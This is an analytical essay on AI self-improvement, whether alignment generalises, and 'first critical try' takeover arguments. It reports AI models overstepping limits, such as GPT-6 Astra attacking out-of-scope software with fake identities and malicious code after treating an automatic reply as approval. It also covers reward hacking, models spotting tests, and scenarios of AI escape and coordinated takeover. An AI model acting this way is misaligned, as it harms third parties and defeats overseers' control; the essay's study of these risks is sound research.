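The shortage of computing power for experiments is the most important limit on how quickly AIs could speed up AI research. AIs doing research could get more from the available computing power by writing more efficient code, catching mistakes before an experiment starts, choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas on smaller models. But Lourie and colleagues found that small experiments can mislead, so some of the AIs' ideas would still need a test at full size, and a company has enough computing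 power for only a few of those tests.

Forethought's equations assume that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing computing power, although with diminishing returns. This assumption is wrong if research requires experiments that no amount of labour can replace. Adding researchers would then eventually achieve nothing, and progress would be only as fast as growth in the supply of chips, whatever the historical value of *r*. Nobody has tested the assumption directly. A test could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover, but at frontier scale it would need a frontier company's hardware.

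Tasks that are hard to automate also limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. The last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest, such as deciding which question deserves a month of work. Most benchmarks for AI research test software engineering and measure little of this kind of judgment. The models' failure at METR's test-design task suggests that they still lack it. However, these tasks mainly delay the feedback loop, because people will no longer limit its speed once AI systems can do them.

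Training a new frontier model also takes months, and nobody can use the model until it exists, however many AI researchers are available. Forethought argues that better software also makes training more efficient. When efficiency doubles, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. It can also split the gain, but faster training means less improvement per model. Including this trade-off in the follow-up paper's simulation led to much the same broad conclusion. Companies can also improve a model after pre-training, or build better tools around it, without starting again. One such improvement often raises performance on a particular type of task as much as five times the training computation would.

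### What the companies' data show

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of how much AI research is done by AI. In August 2026, its systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026), a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. AI also wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

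Both figures measure shares of work, not speed. If AI did 26% of research instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps people with the other 74%, or smaller, since people have to check its output. The figures also call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work its AI had led. But the rise from 1% to 26% in five months is too large for noisy ratings alone to explain.

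OpenAI reported, according to GovAI, that by September its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days. But in October its agents still failed at most tasks lasting four to eight hours, and Naam found them reliable only on much shorter ones. These findings can all be true if researchers give agents the long tasks that suit them and discard the failures. This can save a lot of time, but it needs people who can tell good results from bad ones, so it is still some way from the closed loop in Forethought's model.

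CSET's *When AI Builds AI* explains that some people in the field see this kind of evidence as the beginning of the loop that Good described, while others see something closer to the arrival of spreadsheets. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a letter from July 2026 in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies argued that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. In interviews a year earlier, 20 of 25 leading researchers had called such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those interviewed agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics do not, but they also work among people who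 have staked their careers on rapid progress.

METR's 11-week study of Anthropic gives the best evidence that AI has already sped up progress. It found that Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, but it did not establish why. According to Zvi, METR thought that AI doing research probably accounted for most of the change. Its staff saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's result, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5.

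The study has two weaknesses. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part that matters most for predicting what comes next. The study also attributes Anthropic's progress to AI, but Naam suggests the company may have been partly catching up with its rivals.

A doubling of speed also doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. While AI takes over more and more research tasks, progress will speed up even if diminishing returns are severe, just as it would if more staff were hired. Once there is little left to take over, the pace will start to fall if *r* is below 1 and keep rising if *r* is above 1. Zvi notes that extending the current trend puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but this extrapolation goes beyond the available evidence.

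### The warning from Hinton, Bengio and company scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, warn in the September 2026 paper that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Their co-authors include OpenAI's Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

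Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) reports that once AI reaches expert level, the computing power a single leading company already owns could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

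The paper's values for the strength of the loop, *r*, come from historical estimates in three areas of AI research. The Chinese journalist Dong (董), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gives the central values as about 1.2 to 1.9. According to the paper's calculations, if AI took over all of the research and these values held, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Work that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

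In the simple model, this result depends heavily on where *r* falls in the range. Suppose software starts by doubling every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the pace in 2025. At *r* = 1.9, software has to become about 130 times better before it doubles ten times as fast, which takes around 19 months. At *r* = 1.2, it has to become a million times better, which takes more than four years. A tenfold speed-up within a year and a half therefore requires a value near the top of the range or a faster start, which millions of new researchers might provide. The doubt about computing power that applies to Epoch's estimates applies here too, because the historical data come from a period when researchers kept getting more chips.

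*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the paper itself calls an explosion far from certain and lists limited computing power, diminishing returns, hard-to-automate tasks and slow training runs as things that could prevent it. Dong adds that there may not be enough good natural text for training after 2028, and nobody knows how well artificial data could replace it. Current models also disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, which makes them less useful as researchers. According to the paper, the productivity gains from AI have not clearly passed the threshold for explosive growth, although the newest systems are probably getting close to it.

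That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The paper makes a good case that the loop could run away, but gives much weaker support for the claim that it will. Several of its authors help to lead companies that might gain if people believe their products will soon be enormously powerful. But Hinton left Google and has spent years warning about the technology, and the additional government oversight the paper calls for would constrain the companies too.

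The paper also warns that an explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one. Suppose a second company follows the path in the r = 1.2 row of the first table, three months behind the leader. After three months, the leader's software is about 11 times better than its rival's. After 6.3 months, it is about 70 times better, though the rival is still only three months behind. This weakens Hanson's reason for doubting that one project could get far ahead. A company with millions of AIs doing research would have, in its own data centres, much of the large community he thought necessary, though it would still lack the users.

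### Fast change without a jump

Eth and Davidson stress that their analysis depends only on ordinary software improvements feeding back into research, so none of this requires a discontinuity. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes just 11% less time than the one before, so a researcher at the company would see each new version as a modest advance on the last. Yet Forethought estimates that the effective computing power used in AI development, which counts software improvements as if they were extra chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the thousandfold improvement in the table would take three years, rather than about six months.

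The loop could therefore fit Christiano's argument for continuity, in which a slightly worse AI always comes before a better one, and still leave very little time between them. Christiano now expects much faster gains in capability within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This expectation is compatible with his earlier view on jumps.

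People outside the company might still experience a jump. If it released one model at the start of the process and the next six months later, the nine doublings its staff had seen would reach the public as a single improvement of more than 500 times. Companies have reasons to delay releases in this way, since an AI that does research may be worth more to them for internal work than as a product. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

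## Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

If AI systems help to build their successors, developers will need each new model to behave at least as well as the last, often in situations that neither has encountered before. Testing is their main way to check this. How far they can rely on good test results depends on whether alignment carries over to new situations as reliably as capability does.

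### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that it will not. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", which combines three premises:

1. **Capabilities generalise far.** Some team trains an AI whose abilities reach so far beyond its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and threatens the whole world more or less by itself. It needs no special training for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.
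2. **Alignment does not generalise with them.** The AI's good behaviour turns out to have depended on the situations it was used to.
3. **Earlier safety methods fail at that point.** Techniques that worked on weaker systems no longer keep this one under control.

Soares's conclusion depends on all three. An AI could gain very general abilities and still pursue what its developers intend, or its alignment could weaken but the developers' existing methods could still restore it.

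He separates capability from alignment mainly because many different training tasks reward the same basic skills, such as forming accurate beliefs and making workable plans. Once a system starts to acquire those skills, almost everything it encounters pushes it to improve them. But it can use those skills to pursue almost any goal, and nothing comparable pushes its goal towards the one its developers intended.

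Greater skill could also undo some of the earlier training. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind, whose staff train an AI in many video games. It learns to pursue goals they describe in English, to leave a game when certain characters tell it to, and to avoid stripping a game world of its resources. It also answers moral dilemmas correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then its abilities start to reach far beyond games. The staff's training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but the training to accept shutdown stops working, because an AI that has been shut down can't achieve much.

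None of this requires an AI that redesigns itself. Soares points out that humans surpassed every other animal without being able to rebuild their own brains.

Soares defends the third premise in a follow-up essay on the research proposals of the time. One proposal was to train a second system to read what an AI knows and warn developers if the AI starts to consider deception. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The operators might learn to decode vision very well, and then find their tools useless when one species invents language and abstract mathematics.

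Soares also considers the objection that every step of training can teach an AI a little about how to act effectively and a little about what its developers want. He replies that many of the AI's gains may not come from training, much as most of what modern people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Developers would then have no training step in which to correct the AI's goals while its abilities grew.

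Soares expects AI systems to improve on alignment tests before the sharp left turn, which would falsely reassure people. He admits that this is inconvenient, because sceptics may see nothing to change their minds until it is too late. He writes that a proper scientific understanding of intelligence could change his own mind, as could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without such a turn. But he doesn't say which levels, so it's unclear whether the last four years of increasingly capable models are evidence for or against his view. That view therefore has to be judged on his arguments, the most important of which is a comparison with human evolution.

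### What human evolution can show

Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, either directly or through relatives. The apes knew nothing about genes, but they ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and in their surroundings those drives led to plenty of offspring. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand reproduction and could have made it their aim. Instead they invented condoms and went on enjoying good food for its own sake. Soares takes this as a case where abilities that evolved on the savannah generalised well enough to get people to the Moon, while "alignment" with natural selection did not generalise.

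In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that human ability took off because people began to pass on knowledge through culture, and that this reason does not apply to AI. Without culture, everything an animal learns dies with it. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion small updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of each generation's learning, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genes could change.

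On this account, human brains had been improving fairly smoothly, with no sudden leap in their ability to generalise, and culture ended an enormous waste of learning. AI developers have no similar waste to eliminate, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result. They do start each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old work would help far less than culture helped humans.

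Pope also rejects the comparison as evidence about alignment. A person alive today grew up in the modern world with a new brain that learned from modern experiences, rather than acquiring values on the prehistoric savannah and then moving to a city. In machine learning terms, prehistoric and modern people come from two different training runs, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a system trained in one setting is used in another. Like Kraus, he adds that developers can intervene during training, which natural selection could not do.

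His account of culture is persuasive, and it removes most of the support that evolution gave to the idea of a sudden jump in ability. The comparison with evolution is still somewhat relevant to values. Each modern brain is new, but it has much the same appetites as a prehistoric one, and those appetites now lead to very different behaviour.

Pope thinks rapid progress could still happen if AI systems took over AI research, or if they gathered and refined their own training data. He expects alignment methods to mostly keep working in either case. For the first case, he listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that no advance would ruin any of the techniques. For example, he expects training on human ratings to work about as well on models that use the improved balance of parameters and data found in 2022. He made an exception for methods that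 depend on the details of a model's internal structure.

This was a prediction, not an experimental result, though Pope suggested testing it by picking a technique and an advance at random and measuring whether the advance weakens the technique. His list of eleven advances also makes the prediction look safer than it was, because most of them made training more efficient or more stable, and nobody would expect 8-bit arithmetic to change a model's goals. None of them resembles the reinforcement learning on long tasks that developers have since expanded. Pope was more worried about AI systems that choose their own training data, because he thinks models get their values mostly from data.

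### The case that alignment carries over better

Some researchers disagree with Soares and think alignment will probably carry over to new situations better than capabilities do. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, starts from the fact that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. For example, checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, years before they are good at getting it.

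He sees the same pattern in AI. Developers often train a model using a reward model, which scores its answers and can work well even as a small addition to a much larger network. A system can also handle uncertainty about values by treating anything doubtful as bad, but no rule that simple will make it good at acting in a complicated world. Because people constantly write about their values, a language model learns a great deal about those values from ordinary text.

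The argument makes it unlikely that a very capable AI would misunderstand what people want, but Soares never claimed that it would. He accepts that language models can answer moral questions as well as other questions. His concern is whether the AI will act on the answers, and he thinks people who find the answers reassuring have misunderstood the problem. Millidge himself says he does not fully understand how to instil values in an AI, and warns that a capable model could find answers that its reward model rates too highly, especially if the reward model is much weaker.

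*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a more recent essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a reason why an AI's motives might go wrong even when its understanding does not. It compares two flaws that a model could pick up in training. In the first, the training data leads the model to believe that the answer to a logarithm problem nearly always starts with the digit 2. When it later does the calculations for a suspension bridge, its results are wrong, so it has good reason to find the mistake. In the second, the data is meant to teach niceness but accidentally rewards flattery, and the model comes to value making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't make any calculation fail, so whether the model tries to change depends on what else it values.

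The essay also questions whether good behaviour in training is good evidence in the first place. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, an AI that really cared about them would sometimes pass up a higher score, and training would favour one that didn't care. Developers would then be selecting the wrong model even before it faced an unfamiliar situation.

These examples show why flawed motives might last, but the essay has no measurements of how often they do. A developer who sees users becoming dependent on a model can still retrain it. The flaw lasts only if nobody notices it or nobody can fix it, so the dispute depends partly on how closely people supervise the AI.

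### How much an AI does alone

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reconciles the two sides by considering how closely people supervise the AI. He agrees that people could give an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet, just as a person can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one. If they also review its work at each step, they can clarify what they want whenever it finds a new option. He thinks the pessimists are instead describing an AI that learns by itself for a long time and reaches ideas that nobody has had the chance to judge.

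In learning of that kind, the learner comes up with ideas, picks out the good ones, and builds further ideas on them. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out knowing more mathematics. AlphaZero improved at chess in a similar way, but it could use the rules of the game to check which moves had worked. Law, business and philosophy have no check that dependable, so a learner in those fields needs a good sense of which ideas are plausible. When Byrnes wrote, he thought publicly available models did not combine all three steps to any significant degree, but he expected later systems to do so.

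An AI that could learn like this would create its own distribution shift, because each discovery would give it options it didn't have in training. Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism of the evolution analogy and replaces the analogy with a story in which an imaginary designer called Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and an interest in new places, tests them in Africa, and finds that they behave as she hoped. When she returns in 2025, humans have ice cream, some explore video game worlds without leaving the house, and some take drugs to change the appetites she gave them.

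Ev resembles an AI developer more than natural selection does, because she chooses the drives deliberately and tests the result. Her tests were accurate, but they failed to predict modern life because the humans went on to create a world she hadn't tested them in. Byrnes acknowledges the biggest difference, which is that Ev left for 100,000 years, while AI developers can keep watching.

Small improvements from one model to the next do not limit how far a single model might go if it could keep learning by itself. Byrnes made this point in reply to a reader who argued that if each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the methods that work on one should work on the next. Byrnes noted that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. This is a real gap in the reader's argument, although a model that learned in this way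 would still take time, and people could stop to check on it.

Later models have come closer to what Byrnes described, at least within a single task. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined information from different systems and built their own tools. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra almost 43 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra about 15. However, a model's weights do not change during such a run, so nothing it learned carries over to the next one unless someone has saved its notes.

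Byrnes considers several reasons for optimism and finds none of them sufficient. People could stay involved in every step, but he expects companies to build AIs that no longer need them. Anthropic's figures on AI-led research suggest that supervision there is already getting lighter. An AI's good motives might also survive its discoveries, but Byrnes considers this an open question that needs more work. Developers could aim for more robust motives than the ones Ev chose, but those would have to survive successive waves of new ideas, and there is no historical precedent for that. He leans towards pessimism, though he expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years rather than a single training run.

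### Training that spreads further than intended

Experiments can measure how training a model in one area changes its behaviour in others, and the effects have sometimes surprised researchers. But no experiment on today's models can show what would happen after a sharp left turn.

In 2025, studies by Betley and colleagues, Anthropic and others found that a model that learns one kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarises these results. Anthropic's November study concerned reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, so training it to write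 bad code could make it more likely to adopt the character of someone who behaves badly in general.

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote synthetic conversations designed to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 areas such as law, health and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. A good answer suggests a safer workaround or a very small trial instead of updating the whole fleet.

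The researchers gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, but for one of them they replaced 5% of the standard training with these conversations. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and safety, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

To check that the special training did not simply overlap with the tests, the researchers repeated the experiment using only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code. The researchers also tried to make the original model behave worse by training it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour worsened, but less than the comparison model's.

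This is encouraging evidence that alignment training can teach a model more than how to behave in the cases it has seen. But the two models had about the same capability, so the experiment can't show whether good behaviour would persist after a large increase in capability, which is what Soares doubts. OpenAI also built many of the tests itself. And if a small amount of training can improve behaviour in unrelated areas, a small mistake in training may damage it just as widely.

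The same paper compares the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average correlation between two tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean that both ranked the models identically. The scores shared more of a pattern than chance would produce, but a model's good result on one test was still a poor guide to its result on another.

### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

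AISI (2026) ran a security test inside a simulation to measure how often OpenAI's models would attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some models carried out supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's methods included deceiving developers with fake identities and adding malicious code to open-source projects.

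Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets. Unclear instructions may therefore explain part of the original rate, but not all.

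Some of the increase may also come from skill, because these percentages count only completed attacks, and a weaker model might try just as often but succeed less. Astra is a far better attacker than Sol, which failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, using Sol's rate to predict Astra's would have given an answer that was wrong by a factor of more than four.

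AISI ran the tests before Astra's release, with the filters that normally block this kind of activity switched off, so the rates do not apply to the product customers use. AI models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

Other models have already done something similar on the live internet. In an earlier AISI evaluation, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and Sol took the other two.

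OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also says a model's awareness of being tested limits what these results can show.

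Both findings could be accurate, because a model could behave better than its predecessor in everyday programming and worse in a security test where the task includes attacking something. The low correlation between alignment tests makes such disagreement unsurprising, and makes "better aligned" hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the developer tested. AISI's result is a good reason not to assume that an improvement on one set of tasks extends to others.

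### What a clean test record can prove

Even a perfect record leaves room for many failures when a model has enough users. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and one use does not affect another. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would give the system a 5% chance of passing them all. For large *n*, that rate is about 3/*n*.

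| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one failure in a billion uses by this method.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a model will respond to each prompt with a particular kind of harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny. This gives more information per trial than recording only whether the model gave a harmful answer. A few prompts are much riskier than the rest, and the highest probability in a sample of prompts rises in a regular way as the sample gets larger. The researchers extend that pattern to forecast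 how risky the worst prompts would be in a set up to a thousand times as large as the one they tested.

A developer could use this forecasting method to learn about a failure before it happened in a test. But someone first has to specify which behaviour to look for, and the test prompts have to resemble the ones people will use. An attacker who deliberately searches for the worst prompt will find it sooner than the forecast suggests. The forecast would also be too low if the model behaved better in tests than in real use.

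The figures in the table depend on the same assumption that tests resemble use. In the Astra results, for example, the behaviour occurred in 29.2% of runs of AISI's test. Ten runs would have had about a 97% chance of revealing it at least once, but a million runs of ordinary coding tasks might never have done so. AISI designed the test using information from earlier incidents, so it knew roughly what to look for. It says that finding kinds of failure that no previous model has shown remains an urgent and unsolved problem.

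## What it means to have only one try

Developers can learn from a failed test because they are still in charge afterward. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they will not be in charge after the failure that matters most. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into two periods. In the Before period, no AI system can kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. In the After period, one or more superintelligences could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align AI in the Before period, and the alignment has to hold in the After period. The first critical try comes when the After period begins, because from then on nobody could correct a failure of alignment.

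They argue that such a point will come and that methods which worked until then will probably fail when it does. Some critics accept that the point will come but doubt that the methods will fail.

### What a safe test leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem by imagining someone who is considering making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the real job. He also couldn't yet order the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial couldn't show whether he would do so once he could. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who has to judge how his daughters will treat him once he has given them his power.

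Developers could test an AI by tricking it into believing it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that people can fool. Being told about a weapon is also different from having built one and understanding how it works. Developers might instead read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI minds work, which nobody could test under the conditions that matter until an AI had the opportunity.

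Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it fails far outside the conditions it was tested in. It would give the wrong course for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Soares's earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, uses this example and adds that Newton's theory is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, which is one reason to give the first very powerful AI the least demanding task that would serve its purpose. People can therefore partly choose how far they have to go beyond what they have tested.

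These examples show that a theory can pass every available test and still fail, but not how often that happens. One participant in a later online discussion of the book pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change of conditions causes a failure only if it affects how the machine works. For AI, the treacherous turn is a good candidate for such a change, since an AI with goals that people would oppose has a reason to behave well only while it is weak. An AI without such goals would have no reason to change. The argument is therefore strongest if developers can't tell whether a model has such goals, and the evidence on how behaviour shifts between tests and use suggests that they often can't be sure.

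### Why irreversibility alone is not alarming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that people face first critical tries all the time. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes it isn't poisoned. If that assumption is wrong, they won't be able to learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true.

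The same goes for larger stakes. Suppose scientists plan a small experiment near a supervolcano, and all the evidence suggests that it can't set off an eruption. They would have no second chance if they were wrong, but they are very unlikely to be wrong. Human extinction is irreversible by definition, but to be alarmed by a particular risk of it, people also need some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely.

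Carlsmith also questions the idea that people must "get it right", since this suggests that only skilful work can prevent disaster. Even if the scientists thought the experiment had a 10% chance of causing an eruption, every way of doing it might in fact be safe. Similarly, developers might be unsure whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, when in fact their training method never produces models that pretend. They would survive without having solved anything. It would still be reckless to go ahead while believing there was a 10% chance of catastrophe.

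People can also learn a great deal before the critical try by running experiments, and perhaps by catching weaker AIs trying to escape or seize power. Carlsmith thinks the real worry is that these lower-stakes cases won't resemble the critical one closely enough. That claim is specific to AI and needs its own evidence, because the permanence of extinction doesn't support it.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

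Carlsmith places the critical try at the point when people's safety would first depend on AI systems' motives. That point comes when AI systems would succeed if they tried to take over, so that people are safe only if the systems choose not to try. Until then, an attempt would fail, and people are safe whatever the systems want. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could reach that point.

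| Who has the advantage | What disaster would require | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | That agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Several agents that can coordinate | All of them try, and they work together | Depend less on AI agents for protection, and keep them from coordinating |
| Several agents acting separately within a short period | All of them seek power at about the same time | Very hard, since blocking communication is not enough |
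| Several agents acting separately over a long period | All of them seek power at some point in that period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they have a common origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so a million running copies could be a single agent. Two models from different companies would be two agents even if their goals matched.

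Yudkowsky's stories of disaster usually involve an AI that could take over without help from other AIs. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no such AI ever exists. This means spreading power widely, including power from AI, and improving defences as fast as attacks improve. An intelligence explosion would make this much harder, because one company's AI could become far more capable than anything that might restrain it.

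The obvious way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other AIs. A company might need one to defend its network against an AI hacker and another to check work that no employee can follow. But the AIs that protect people from other AIs might be able to defeat people if they all joined forces. Similarly, in many countries no soldier could overthrow the government alone, but enough soldiers together could.

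People could avoid this danger by relying partly on AI tools that don't pursue goals, on ordinary technology whose workings they can verify, or on defences that take far fewer resources than the attacks they stop. They could also deny AI agents any private channel for making plans. Carlsmith doubts that this would work against highly superintelligent agents whose dealings nobody understands, and he expects some group of AIs to eventually have this kind of advantage if development continues unabated. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a scheme in which superintelligences police each other would also have to work the first time.

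AIs could also overwhelm people without sharing a plan. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto servers in one country, then another doing the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the escapes are only a few days apart, people may still be dealing with the first AI when the second escapes.

Many AIs are unlikely to rebel at the same moment without a shared cause, but a war or natural disaster could give them all a better chance at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to rebel, either to share the gains or because they expect tighter controls once people have dealt with the first AI.

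If two separate AI agents escape six months apart, people may have regained full control before the second escape. An advantage gained from escapes this far apart would be the most worrying kind for AIs to have, since they wouldn't need to act at even roughly the same time. It is also easier to prevent than an advantage gained from escapes close together, because it takes longer. An AI incident response team that takes weeks to contain an escape gives far less protection than one that takes hours.

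The list doesn't cover every way of losing control. A reply to Carlsmith's essay argues that, before any AI could defeat them, people could start a process they are unable or unwilling to stop, such as handing over decisions to AI because it is faster. The handover might then give AI an advantage.

Developers may be unable to tell when a critical try begins. Carlsmith notes that an attempt at takeover would have some probability of success, so the odds might rise steadily from one model to the next, with no clear point at which a model gains the advantage. Developers could also miss a dangerous ability because they tested the model with unsuitable prompts or software. Deciding to release a model because it couldn't take over even if it tried is also a critical try, since the estimate of the model's capability has to be right.

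### Whether the claim depends on a sudden jump

Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, argues that the claim that people get only one try depends on AI progress being discontinuous. If progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will have "more than one shot at the goal", because they can work on today's systems and apply the results to slightly better ones. Collier finds it hard to believe that all such attempts must fail unless superintelligence differs radically from everything before it, and she complains that the book under review hardly defends its claim of a fast takeoff.

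Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He points out that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much and becomes vastly superintelligent only well after people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers discover so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers would have learned a lot from earlier space missions, but they would still have only one attempt.

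Harms agrees that a long, slow period with weaker AIs would help. But he objects to calling its lessons extra tries at the goal, because people would be learning from failures at related and probably easier goals. Developers may learn something useful from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with one that could succeed.

Harms is right that a critical try can exist without a sudden jump in capability. But a jump does affect the odds of disaster, as Collier argues, because lessons carry over better between similar systems. Gradual progress is therefore a serious objection to the book's claim that disaster is nearly certain, though not to the claim that the risk exists. In the comments on Harms's essay, one defender of the book agreed that it doesn't prove disaster is certain.

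Collier replied that she still reads the book as a story of discontinuity, because it assumes that at some level of intelligence AI capabilities must overwhelm every method of control. She wrote that calling capabilities "deep" and control methods "shallow" is only a choice of adjectives, and that the book would need to explain how anyone could tell a deep solution from a shallow one.

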